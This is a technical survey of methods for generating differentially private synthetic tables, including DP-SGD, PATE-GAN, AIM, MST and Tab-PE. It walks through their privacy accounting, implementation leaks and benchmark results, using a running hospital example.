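If each batch contains 1% of the data, a given record is not used in 99% of the steps. An attacker doesn't know which steps used the record, so the epsilon of each step falls to roughly 1% of what it would be if every step used it.

The program must also calculate the total privacy loss over thousands of training steps. Adding up the epsilons would overstate it. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues instead starts from the privacy loss of each outcome, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability with the record to its probability without it. It averages the exponentiated loss at several "orders", where higher orders give more weight to rare, revealing outcomes. The logarithms of these averages add up across steps, and the accountant converts the totals to an epsilon at the end.

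For 10,000 steps with 1% batches, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, down from 9.34 with the best earlier method. As a rule of thumb, ε is proportional to the sampling rate and to the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to the noise, so taking four times as many steps doubles ε.

Even in the original work, the epsilon that Abadi and colleagues calculated applies to a slightly different algorithm from the one they ran. Their proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but for efficiency they shuffled the records and cut them into batches of fixed size.

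### Where the noise goes

In a GAN, only the discriminator is trained directly on real rows, so only the discriminator needs DP-SGD, as *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator, so the same privacy guarantee applies to it by post-processing. DP-GAN and DP-CTGAN are the usual differentially private GANs for tables.

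GANs are hard to train even without differential privacy, and a noisy discriminator gives the generator worse feedback. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) found private GANs sensitive to their settings and difficult to train across datasets. Results can also differ widely between runs with the same settings. In *DP-2Stage* (2024), Afonja, Wang and colleagues trained DP-GAN five times on an airline passenger survey at ε = 1. Classifiers trained on the synthetic rows had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 40 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 24. Retraining until a good run appears uses more of the privacy budget.

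Training a diffusion model with differential privacy involves two kinds of noise. The noise added to records is part of the learning task and gives no formal privacy guarantee by itself. Differential privacy adds separate noise to the gradient of the denoising loss, which measures how well the network predicts the noise added to a record. This loss varies a lot with the amount of noise the record receives. Ordinary training averages out the variation over many steps, but in private training every step uses up some of the privacy budget.

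*Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) describes a remedy called noise multiplicity. The program makes several noisy copies of each record, averages their losses and clips the single gradient that results. The extra copies require more computation but don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the record's total influence stays within the same limit. That work concerns images, but DP-SGD also works with diffusion models for tables. *SurvDiff* (2025) applied it at ε = 8 to survival data, which record how long patients go before an event such as death.

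A language model learns to predict the next token, so its loss for a row is the sum of its prediction errors over the row's whole text. DP-SGD clips the gradient of that sum and adds noise. If the text is "age is 32, sex is female", the noise disrupts learning of the column names and the word "is" as well as the patient's details. Afonja and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model, struggled to learn even this fixed wording under DP-SGD.

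### Teachers that vote

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) adds noise to votes instead of gradients. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) split the private data into separate slices and train one "teacher" model on each, without noise. The teachers then vote on the label of each record in an unlabelled public dataset. PATE adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning label. A "student" model learns from the public records and these labels. The organisation can publish the student but must keep the teachers secret.

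Each private record is in only one slice, so it can change only one teacher's vote. Suppose 250 teachers vote 240 to 10, and each count receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40. The noise reverses the result about once in 42,000 votes, and changing one teacher's vote barely affects that probability. If the vote is 130 to 120, the noise reverses the result 43% of the time, and changing one vote has a larger effect. An answer therefore reveals little about any one record when the teachers agree, and Papernot and colleagues reduce the privacy loss further by refusing to answer when a noisy check suggests that the teachers disagree. On a census table for predicting income, their student reached 83.7% accuracy at ε = 1.90, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without privacy.

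An epsilon calculated from the actual votes depends on the private data, so publishing it can leak information. Papernot and colleagues add noise to the epsilon before releasing it, which raises it by less than 50%.

A hospital may have no suitable public records for the student. *PATE-GAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses the generator's output instead. Each teacher is a discriminator that learns to distinguish its slice of real rows from generated ones. The teachers vote on whether new generated rows look real, and a student discriminator learns from the noisy results. The generator then trains against the student, and neither receives any real rows.

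This design has its own drawbacks. The student gets feedback only on the kinds of rows that the generator already produces. Also, only one teacher was trained on the record of the 89-year-old with nephropathy, and the others can outvote it. This protects her privacy but makes it hard for the generator to learn about patients like her.

In *PATE-TabTransGAN*, Youssef and Woźniak (2026) replaced PATE-GAN's student with a transformer that treats each column as a token, so that it can learn relationships between columns. They trained five types of classifier on synthetic rows, tested them on real ones, and averaged their AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

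| Dataset | Epsilon | PATE-GAN | DP-CTGAN | PATE-TabTransGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 3 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.649 |
| Breast cancer | 4 | not reported | 0.660 | 0.745 |
| Cardio | 2 | 0.465 | 0.683 | 0.679 |
| Cervical cancer | 2 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.545 |

Youssef and Woźniak attribute the gains over PATE-GAN to the transformer, but they also changed the generator and the type of noise, and they copied the scores for the older methods from another paper. When they repeated the Adult test with the two income classes swapped, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. Swapping the labels shouldn't affect AUC, so they attribute the drop to retraining. This 0.08 drop is about as large as their model's lead on the breast cancer data and twice its lead on the cervical cancer data.

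The student learns from the teachers' votes, so the teachers may also limit what the transformer can learn. Each teacher is a logistic regression, which weighs each column separately. It can detect too many 89-year-olds or too many asthma patients, but it can't directly detect an unlikely combination of age and diagnosis. Logistic regression was also the best or joint-best classifier by AUC on every synthetic dataset. Youssef and Woźniak think this may be because the teachers pass on mainly linear patterns.

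The stated epsilons are also doubtful. The paper calculates the privacy loss from each vote with a formula for noise that satisfies pure differential privacy, which Gaussian noise does not. Papernot and colleagues proved a different formula for Gaussian noise. The paper's formula can understate the loss. For example, with noise of standard deviation 10 and a count 20 votes past the halfway mark, it gives a loss of 0.0032 at order 5, but changing one vote can produce a true loss of 0.0044. The algorithm also returns its vote-dependent epsilon without added noise.

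### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

The developer first trains the model on public data in the normal way, then fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD. Because the model has learned general patterns from the public data, it needs to learn less from the private records. Only the fine-tuning uses the privacy budget. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* describes this approach for image diffusion models.

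Large pretrained models receive more total noise, because it grows with the number of parameters. At the settings in the earlier example, a model with 100 million parameters would receive a noise vector of length about 39, while the averaged gradient would have length at most 1. Running the diffusion on compressed records reduces the noise by allowing a smaller model. Freezing most of the parameters and training only a small added set also reduces it.

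The guarantee covers only data processed through DP-SGD. If the starting model was already trained on the private records without noise, adding noise during fine-tuning can't undo what it memorised. A hospital that fine-tunes a model previously trained without noise on its own patients' records has no valid guarantee for those patients. Developers often don't know exactly what data a pretrained language model was trained on, so this problem can be hard to rule out. The same uncertainty affects benchmarks, since web training text may include popular public tables such as Adult, which would make a model's results look better than they would on a confidential table.

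DP-2Stage adapts this approach to tables. It first teaches GPT-2 the format of a row, so that the private stage is mainly for learning the values. For the first stage, Afonja and colleagues used either an unrelated public table or an artificial one with the private table's column names and random values drawn uniformly from each column's range or list of categories. They then fine-tuned the model on the private rows with DP-SGD, weighting errors on values more heavily than errors on column names and punctuation.

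They also kept the columns in a fixed order. GReaT shuffles the columns at every step so that the model doesn't rely on their order. Shuffling generally helps in ordinary training, but under DP-SGD it made the values harder to predict.

The table gives F1 scores (± standard deviation across runs) for classifiers trained on the synthetic rows. The private models have ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For DP-2Stage with public data, the score is the better of the results from two public tables.

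| Generator | Adult (income) | Airline survey | Texas hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without privacy | 69 | 90 | 84 |
| GPT-2 with DP-SGD only | 28 ± 15 | 61 ± 7 | 55 ± 10 |
| DP-2Stage, random values first | 21 ± 12 | 69 ± 9 | 24 ± 14 |
| DP-2Stage, public table first | 32 ± 13 | 55 ± 18 | 75 ± 4 |
| DP-CTGAN | 42 ± 20 | 67 ± 8 | 64 ± 11 |

The public first stage clearly helped on the Texas data. On the other two tables, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and DP-CTGAN had the highest average on Adult. The language models were better at reproducing single columns. On Adult, DP-2Stage's column distributions overlapped the real ones by 87% to 89%, compared with 76% for DP-CTGAN. Matching individual columns evidently did not preserve enough of the relationships between columns that a classifier needs.

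### Leaks outside the privacy budget

The random-value version of DP-2Stage takes its ranges and categories from the private table without adding noise. Afonja and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the stated guarantee. In the hospital table, the top of the range for bills is the 89-year-old's exact bill, and the list of areas shows that someone came from K7X. Removing her record would change both the range and the list.

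Ordinary preprocessing can leak information in the same way. Programs often rescale a column using its smallest and largest values, and CTGAN fits several bell curves to each numerical column before training begins. To make these steps private too, a developer can use limits known in advance, such as ages from 0 to 120, or use part of the privacy budget to estimate them. For the private GANs in the table above, Afonja and colleagues set aside ε = 0.1 from a total of 1 for preprocessing numerical columns.

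The most detailed evidence of such failures concerns PATE-GAN. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, three of them from members of the original team, and found 19 privacy violations. Four of the six read the limits of each column directly from the private data. Two, including the original release, did not implement PATE. They trained a single discriminator on every record and did not track the privacy loss.

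Other implementations had teachers but gave them the wrong data. In the 2021 update from the original team, an indexing error gave every teacher the same slice. In the version in Synthcity, a popular library for synthetic data, each teacher eventually saw the whole dataset. In both cases, one record could influence every teacher's vote, which broke the assumption that it affects only one. The 2021 update also inverted the noise scale, so at the setting used in the tests it added noise with a scale of 0.001 instead of 1,000.

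Ganev and colleagues then ran membership attacks using only the synthetic data. All six implementations were supposed to satisfy ε = 1 but leaked more than that allows, even on a real medical dataset. Two of them had split the data correctly and overestimated the privacy loss, so their code alone may not explain the leak. The original PATE-GAN analysis treats the noise parameter inconsistently and leaves out a condition of the PATE proof it relies on, so even correct code might not provide the stated guarantee.

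Leakage may also have inflated PATE-GAN's published utility scores. The original code takes the exact number of training records with each label as input and uses these counts without noise when generating data. On a credit card dataset in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, classifiers trained on its output had an AUC of 0.50 without these counts and 0.88 with them, compared with a published figure of 0.87. Ganev and colleagues reported the faults in June 2024 to the developers, who had fixed none of them by February 2025.

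## Generating tables from noisy statistics

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every training step. Marginal-based generators choose a limited number of tables of counts, add noise to those counts, then draw rows from a distribution that fits the noisy counts. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, call these three steps select, measure and generate. The last step is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

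### Adding noise to the counts

Suppose a hospital counts its patients by area and diagnosis. Each patient falls into exactly one cell, so adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1. Laplace noise with a scale of 1 on every cell, including the empty ones, therefore gives ε = 1 for the whole table. A table with a thousand cells costs no more privacy than a single count. Here is one possible result for four of the cells:

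| Area | Diagnosis | Patients | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1A | Asthma | 3,000 | +1.4 | 3,001.4 |
| K2C | Type 2 diabetes | 1,250 | −0.6 | 1,249.4 |
| K7X | Interstitial nephropathy | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| K7X | Gout | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

The cell of 3,000 barely changes. Noise moves it by more than 10 only about once in 22,000 releases. The cell of 3 rounds to zero in 4% of releases, including this one, and to 6 or more in another 4%.

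A useful release usually needs several tables. If the hospital splits ε = 1 equally among ten tables, the noise scale rises to 10. The cell of 3,000 still changes by about 0.3% on average, but the cell of 3 now drops to zero or below 39% of the time and at least doubles another 39%.

Gaussian noise is better than Laplace noise for many tables because its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of tables. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation for ten tables is about 14 with Laplace noise and 12 with Gaussian noise. For a hundred tables, it is about 141 with Laplace noise and 37 with Gaussian noise.

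This noise is what prevents memorisation, because fitting the model for longer can't recover details that the noisy counts don't contain.

The same noise distorts counts for small groups, because hiding one patient in a group of three requires changing the count by a large fraction. Shah, Bramblett and colleagues (2026) warn in *PriTabICL* that privacy noise can smooth away patterns, especially those of less common groups. Cormode and colleagues suggest that a secure data environment may be more suitable than synthetic data when there are only a few cases of a rare disease.

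Noise also adds patients who do not exist. At ε = 1, the noisy counts for about 30% of empty cells round to 1 or more, and some of these cells may represent impossible combinations. A publisher who knows which combinations are impossible can fix their counts at zero.

### Fitting a distribution

Noisy tables usually contradict each other. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon drew 1,000 records from the 1940 US census, tabulated sex by labour-force status and labour-force status by school attendance, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the counts. The number of people outside the labour force then added up to 443 in the first table and 458 in the second, while the true number was 347. The noise also changed the count of women in the labour force from 23 to −21.

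Their fitting program, Private-PGM, resolves the contradictions by finding the distribution P that minimises

Σ ‖M_C(P) − y_C‖²

where y_C is the noisy table for a set of columns C, M_C(P) is the table that P implies, and the sum covers all the measured tables. In the census example, the fitted tables agreed on 437 people outside the labour force and put the number of women in it at zero. Both tables were closer to the truth than before the fit, but the 23 women had disappeared.

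Private-PGM stores a graphical model because it can't store a probability for every possible row. One census dataset in *Winning the NIST Contest* had 98 columns and about 5 × 10²⁰⁵ possible rows. The model directly links only columns that appear together in a measured table. If several distributions fit equally well, Private-PGM uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no relationships beyond those the measured tables require.

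In the census example, the fitted model treats sex and school attendance as unrelated among people with the same labour-force status. A program can generate a row by drawing a labour-force status, then drawing sex and school attendance separately, each from the model's distribution for that status. The model also estimates the table of sex by school attendance, which nobody measured. It estimated 122 males in school, close to the true 114, but 219 females instead of 103. Much of that error came from noise, which had raised the number of people in school and outside the labour force from 59 to 171.

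### MST

The choice of tables determines which relationships the synthetic data can preserve. MST, short for maximum spanning tree, chooses just enough pairs of columns to connect them all:

1. Count the values in each column and add Gaussian noise.
2. Merge all values whose noisy count is less than three standard deviations of the noise into one value, "other".
3. For every pair of columns, predict the table of counts as if the columns were unrelated. The pair's score is the total difference between the predicted and real tables.
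4. Choose a pair at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. Repeat, considering only pairs that join columns not yet connected, until all the columns form a single tree.
5. Count the chosen pairs and add Gaussian noise.
6. Fit a distribution with Private-PGM and generate rows. Replace each "other" with one of the merged values, in equal shares.

The choice in step 4 has to be random because the scores come from real patients. If the program always took the highest score, one patient's record could decide which pair it chose. This random selection method, called the exponential mechanism, uses part of the privacy budget. MST uses one third of its budget for selection and two thirds for measurement.

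The hospital table has five columns, so MST would measure four of the ten possible pairs. If all four include diagnosis, synthetic ages and bills will be related only through diagnosis. With a noise standard deviation of 12, step 2 will usually put a diagnosis with far fewer than 36 patients into "other". Synthetic patients with nephropathy would then have the average characteristics of everyone with a rare diagnosis.

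An earlier version of MST won a 2018 competition run by NIST. It chose its tables using public census data from a different state, whereas MST needs no public data. On the competition's final data, MST had an overall error of 0.12 at ε = 0.3, 0.10 at ε = 1 and 0.09 at ε = 8. The runner-up, DPSyn, had errors of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10. Raising ε 27-fold reduced MST's error by only a quarter, which suggests much of the remaining error came from relationships missing from the tree rather than from noise.

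### AIM

The user first gives AIM (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) a workload, which is a weighted list of the tables that matter most for the intended analysis. AIM then chooses tables one at a time and refits the model after each.

1. Measure the single columns with a small part of the budget and fit a model that treats them as unrelated.
2. List the tables in the workload and the smaller tables they contain. Leave out any that would make the model too large for memory.
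3. Score each candidate by how much measuring it should improve the model.
4. Choose a candidate with the exponential mechanism.
5. Measure it with Gaussian noise and refit the model with Private-PGM.
6. If the model barely changed, halve the noise for the next round and make the selection more precise too. Each round then costs four times as much.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then generate rows.

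The score in step 3 is

score = w × (‖real table − model's table‖₁ − √(2/π) × σ × n)

where w is the table's relevance to the workload, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cells. The first term in brackets is the model's current error and the second is the error to expect from noise. Suppose σ is 10 and the weights are equal. A table with 20 cells and a current error of 400 scores 400 − 160 = 240. A table with 200 cells and an error of 900 scores 900 − 1,596 = −696. The second table fits worse, but measuring it would add more error than it removed.

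AIM uses about 10% of its privacy budget to select tables and 90% to measure them. The selection scores add up differences over a whole table, so they can tolerate more noise than the individual counts. For the same set of tables, using 90% of the budget for measurement instead of two thirds reduces the noise in the counts by 14%.

McKenna, Mullins and colleagues made AIM's accuracy easier to interpret by comparing it with that of a random sample of the real records. On their general-purpose workload, the median result was as accurate as a sample of 37% of the records at ε = 10 and 13% at ε = 1. AIM can also estimate upper limits on the error of each workload table from its noisy outputs, without any further loss of privacy. In one test, these limits were conservative, typically four to eight times the actual error.

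In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) used AIM to publish data on roughly 600 students who wore sleep-tracking rings and answered weekly surveys. They trained a model to predict stress from the survey answers. Its R², the share of variation in stress it explained, was 0.710 with the original data, 0.386 at ε = 1 and 0.680 at ε = 5. It fell to 0.641 at ε = 20, so small differences may be due to chance.

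Individual findings were less reliable. In the real ring data, each hour of sleep above a student's own average was associated with a stress score 0.90 points lower. In the synthetic data, the score was 0.13 points higher at ε = 1 and 0.32 points lower at ε = 5. A researcher using the ε = 5 data would find the right direction but only about a third of the effect. AIM's guarantee covers only one row, so a student with several weekly rows has weaker protection than the stated epsilon implies.

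AIM remains in use for new kinds of data. *PRISMA* (2026) uses it to generate synthetic in-car telemetry because it had performed best in an earlier benchmark.

### PrivSyn and GEM

Private-PGM becomes slow or runs out of memory if the measured tables link too many columns. *PrivSyn* (2020) avoids this by working directly on a synthetic table. It privately selects and measures a large set of overlapping pairs of columns, then creates random rows whose single columns match the noisy counts. If the synthetic table has fewer asthma patients in K1B than the noisy count, it changes or duplicates rows to bring the two numbers closer.

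Fully correcting one pair of columns could undo the corrections to another. PrivSyn therefore moves only part of the way towards each pair's target and cycles through the pairs many times, as *DPSyn* (2021) explains. *NetDPSyn* (2024) adapts this method to network traffic.

PrivSyn chooses all its pairs of columns before measuring any, which can waste privacy budget. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues give the example of three perfectly correlated columns. Two pairs are enough to describe all three columns, so AIM could skip the third pair after measuring the first two, but PrivSyn would measure all three pairs.

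*Iterative Methods for Private Synthetic Data* (Liu, Vietri and Wu, 2021) introduces GEM, which represents the distribution with a neural network. In each round, GEM privately selects statistics that the network reproduces badly, measures them with noise and trains the network to match the noisy measurements. The network never trains on real rows, so GEM doesn't need DP-SGD.

### Putting numbers into bins

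All these methods count values, so a program must first divide the range of a column such as the hospital bill into bins. Almost every bill is unique, so a table of exact amounts would contain millions of cells with a count of 0 or 1, and the noise would overwhelm those counts.

McKenna, Mullins and colleagues used 32 bins of equal width. If bills range from $0 to $64,000, each bin covers $2,000. The bill of $48,213.67 falls into the bin from $48,000 to $50,000, and the generator later draws a random amount from within that bin. This prevents it from copying the exact bill, even without the noise. But the asthma bills of about $200 and the diabetes bill of $1,310 share the first bin, so the synthetic data lose the difference between them. Narrower bins would preserve it, but their counts would be smaller and the noise relatively larger.

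Bins chosen directly from the private data can leak in the same way as the column ranges in DP-2Stage. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) avoids this by using differentially private versions of equal-width, equal-count and clustered bins, as well as PrivTree, which was already differentially private. However, McKenna, Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that they "cheat" in the AIM experiments by reading each column's range from the data, because no separate description was available.

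### Patterns across many columns

Tables of one or two columns can completely miss a relationship among three. For example, a dataset might cover 4,000 patients and two drugs, with 1,000 patients taking neither drug, 1,000 only the first, 1,000 only the second and 1,000 both. Everyone who takes exactly one drug has a complication, and nobody else does. In the table of first drug by complication, all four cells contain 1,000 patients, and the same is true of the other two pairs. A generator that used only these tables would treat the three columns as unrelated and assign complications at random.

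A table of all three columns would show the pattern, but there are too many three-column tables to measure them all. The 98 columns of the competition data form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 sets of three. Tables with more columns also divide the same patients among more cells, so each count is smaller relative to the noise.

Common benchmarks may hide this weakness. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, trained classifiers on popular tables such as Adult, and found that letting them combine more columns typically improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. A generator can therefore do well on these tables while missing complex patterns. They propose Tab-PE, which scores whole rows instead of measuring marginals:

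1. Create random candidate rows.
2. Let each real row vote for the candidate most similar to it across all columns.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
4. In early rounds, draw candidates at random in proportion to their noisy votes. In later rounds, keep those with the most votes.
5. Make slightly altered copies of the survivors, with smaller changes each round, and return to step 2.

In each round, adding or removing a patient changes one candidate's count by 1, so the privacy analysis is the same as for a table of counts. The program repeats this analysis for each round, usually 15 to 20 times. For 15 rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 14 votes, so a single patient's vote has almost no effect on which candidates survive.

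Tran, Backurs and colleagues first tested an extended version of the drug example, in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of features is positive. With five features and ε = 1, classifiers trained on Tab-PE's output had an AUC of 0.8. Those trained on the output of any marginal-based method did no better than guessing, even though the tests allowed tables large enough to contain the whole pattern.

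They also tested two real datasets with complex patterns. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on synthetic data generated at ε = 1. PrivGSD is a genetic algorithm that evolves a whole synthetic table to match noisy statistics.

| Training data | Artificial Characters | Person Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Tab-PE | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| PrivGSD | 40.4% | 56.5% |
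| AIM | 23.2% | 59.5% |
| PrivSyn | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GEM | 10.1% | 31.9% |

Tab-PE was clearly the best of these generators, but it still performed far worse than the real data. On popular datasets with simpler patterns, its accuracy was about 1% lower than AIM's. It ran up to 28 times faster than AIM.

Tab-PE is unlikely to solve the problem of rare groups, because a group of three patients can give a candidate only three votes, well below the noise. Its output covered about 90% of the range of real records in the two datasets above, compared with over 98% for AIM. Tab-PE worked best when it generated only 10% to 20% as many rows as the original data, so that each candidate received more votes.

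The published algorithm assumes that the range of each numerical column and the share of rows with each label are public. In a separate test, dropping the assumption about label shares made little difference.

### Private examples for a prompt

A language model can predict a patient's diagnosis from a few labelled rows in its prompt, without further training, but its answers may leak those rows. PriTabICL, the method of Shah and colleagues, replaces the real rows with differentially private synthetic ones. It first uses 30% of the privacy budget to divide the real rows into three clusters of similar records with a noisy clustering algorithm. It then runs PrivSyn or GEM on each cluster with the remaining 70%. Each patient belongs to only one cluster, so every cluster can use the full 70%.

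PriTabICL measures only the pairs of columns that include the label it predicts. The Adult table has 14 other columns, so there are 14 pairs to measure instead of 105. With an equal split of the budget, this reduces the noise by a factor of 2.7. To classify a new person, the program finds the nearest cluster and puts four synthetic rows with each label into the prompt. It can answer any number of queries this way without further privacy loss.

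Shah and colleagues tested PriTabICL with Llama-2-13B-Chat on four datasets at ε = 1, 2 and 4. With PrivSyn, it had a higher average F1 score than ordinary PrivSyn in 8 of the 12 settings. The average gain over all 12 was 1.6 points out of 100, and only one difference was statistically significant. With GEM, it had no average gain. Clustering helped on a dataset of phishing websites, but it leaves fewer records in each group, so the noise is relatively larger.

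The test distinguishes good methods from bad ones poorly, because always predicting the positive label would score 66.7 and prompts with real examples scored only 71.6 to 74.0. A larger epsilon did not consistently improve the results, so the choice of examples and the language model's own errors may have mattered more than the privacy noise.

Choosing the synthetic rows most similar to the new person, with equal numbers for each label, made predictions worse than choosing at random, by an average of 10.7 points with PrivSyn. Similarity between whole rows depends on combinations of many columns, which PrivSyn's column pairs don't preserve well. That can't be the only reason, because the same approach also did worse than random choice with real rows.

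## What differential privacy costs in the usefulness of tables

To measure how much differential privacy reduces a table's usefulness, researchers usually train the same classifier on synthetic rows and on real rows, test both versions on real records kept out of training, and compare the scores. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team prepares its data differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, prepared the data the same way for eight generators and ran them on five tables at ε = 0.2, 1 and 5, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

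### Eight generators on five tables

AIM, PrivSyn and PrivMRF all work from noisy marginals. PrivMRF resembles AIM but starts from a carefully chosen set of marginals, so it needs fewer rounds. RAP++ and PrivGSD adjust a whole synthetic table until it matches noisy statistics. GEM and DP-MERF train a neural network to match such statistics. TabDDPM is a diffusion model, trained here with DP-SGD. Chen and colleagues left out GANs because they had done poorly in earlier work, and language models because their public training data would bias the comparison.

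Two of the tables come from US census data, one from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, one from simulated particle collisions (Higgs) and one from a lending company. The scores below are F1 at ε = 1, averaged over four types of classifier.

| Training data | Income | Employment | Bank | Higgs | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| AIM | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
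| PrivMRF | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RAP++ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| PrivGSD | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GEM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DP-MERF | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| PrivSyn | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| TabDDPM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

AIM and PrivMRF lost between 0.01 and 0.08. Classifiers trained on data from PrivSyn and TabDDPM learned almost nothing. About 88% of the bank's customers turned down its offer, so a classifier that always predicts a refusal gets an F1 of 0.47, averaged over both answers. PrivSyn and TabDDPM got the same score on the bank data at all three budgets.

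PrivSyn and TabDDPM failed in different ways. PrivSyn's errors on counts over three columns were among the lowest in the test, so it would have suited an analyst who only wanted counts. Chen and colleagues think that it fits its marginals one at a time and loses the overall relationships that a classifier needs. TabDDPM did badly on every measure of quality. Its training loss did not settle under DP-SGD, and a larger budget made little difference. Diffusion models can be trained with DP-SGD on images, but Chen and colleagues suspect that tables are harder because exact values matter more.

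Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. On the Higgs data, AIM took 18 minutes with bins of equal width and PrivMRF took 7. AIM took 690 minutes with PrivTree, which chooses the bins privately. Most of the neural methods were faster, partly because they ran on graphics processors.

The choice of tables may favour the marginal-based methods. Tran, Backurs and colleagues list the bank table and census tables from the same source among those dominated by simple relationships, and these make up three of the five tables.

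### Rows, columns and epsilon

Noise in a count does not depend on how many people the count covers. What matters is the noise relative to the count. For a cell that holds a share p of n rows,

relative noise = σ / (p × n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the number of rows halves the relative noise. Since σ is roughly inversely proportional to ε, a hospital with 100,000 patients can use ε = 0.1 and get about the same relative noise as a hospital with 10,000 patients at ε = 1.

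Extra columns increase the error because they add pairs to measure. The income table has 10 columns and 45 pairs, while the loan table has 42 columns and 861 pairs. Measuring every pair at ε = 1 would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 for the income table and 110 for the loan table. A cell with 1% of the rows would be off by about 4.5% in the income table and 8% in the loan table, even though the loan table has more than twice as many rows.

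Numerical columns make this worse. If two columns have 100 bins each, their marginal has 10,000 cells. The 134,658 loans would average 13 per cell, far below the noise of 110. AIM and PrivMRF avoid such marginals because they subtract the expected noise when they score candidates. RAP++ and GEM do not, which may explain part of their deficit.

The next table shows AIM's F1 scores at each budget.

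| Table | Rows | Columns | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55,320 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Employment | 37,881 | 17 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Higgs | 98,049 | 28 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Loans | 134,658 | 42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Raising ε 25-fold improved AIM's score by at most 0.04. On the bank and Higgs data, a gap of 0.05 remained at ε = 5. Much of that gap probably comes from the binning and from patterns across several columns that AIM did not measure, so a larger ε alone would not close it. The tables also differ in how hard they are to predict, so the scores do not isolate the effect of rows or columns.

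The loan table seems to have lost very little for the classifiers, but it did worse on fidelity error. Chen and colleagues define this as the share of rows that would have to move to another cell for the synthetic marginal to match the real one, averaged over pairs of columns. For AIM on the loan data at ε = 1, it was 0.32, compared with 0.10 between two samples of real loans. Most of AIM's errors evidently didn't matter for the classifiers, but they might for someone studying a different column.

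The best number of bins depends on what the table is used for. On the Higgs data, PrivTree reduced the maximum number of bins per column from 100 to 18. AIM's F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67 because each bin held more rows, but its error on three-column counts rose from 0.003 to 0.005 because the bins were coarser.

### A near-total loss and a partial success

At the same epsilon, the loss of usefulness can range from small to severe depending on the generator. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward and colleagues tested DP-2Stage, the language model that learns the format of rows before the private values, at ε = 10 on five common benchmark tables with numerical columns. Training did not converge on one table. On the other four, classifiers trained on the model's output had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

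Generators without differential privacy scored far higher on these benchmarks. RealTabFormer, another language model that writes rows as text, scored 0.92, CTGAN scored 0.85 and GReaT scored 0.83. RealTabFormer and GReaT both start from GPT-2, as DP-2Stage does, so the starting model can't account for DP-2Stage's lower scores.

This result is worse than the one Afonja and colleagues reported for DP-2Stage, whose output was somewhat useful for prediction on hospital and airline data even at ε = 1. Ward and colleagues kept the default settings, and different ones might have helped. Numerical columns may also be harder for a noisy language model, because it writes a number in pieces and one wrong digit can ruin it.

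The results are more encouraging for the behavioural health data that Ghasemizade and colleagues released with AIM. They first reduced the number of columns to limit the noise. The table gives the results at every budget they tried. R² measures how well the survey answers predicted stress. The last two columns, from the sleep-tracking data, give the change in stress score for each week of term and for each hour of sleep above a student's own average.

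| Data | R² | Per week | Per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.710 | −0.33 | −0.90 |
| ε = 1 | 0.386 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| ε = 2 | 0.606 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| ε = 5 | 0.680 | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| ε = 10 | 0.693 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| ε = 20 | 0.641 | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| ε = 50 | 0.726 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| ε = 100 | 0.733 | −0.46 | −0.68 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues judge ε = 5 the best compromise, and the figures support that choice for prediction. At that value, R² has nearly recovered, and the correlations between columns look similar to those in the real data.

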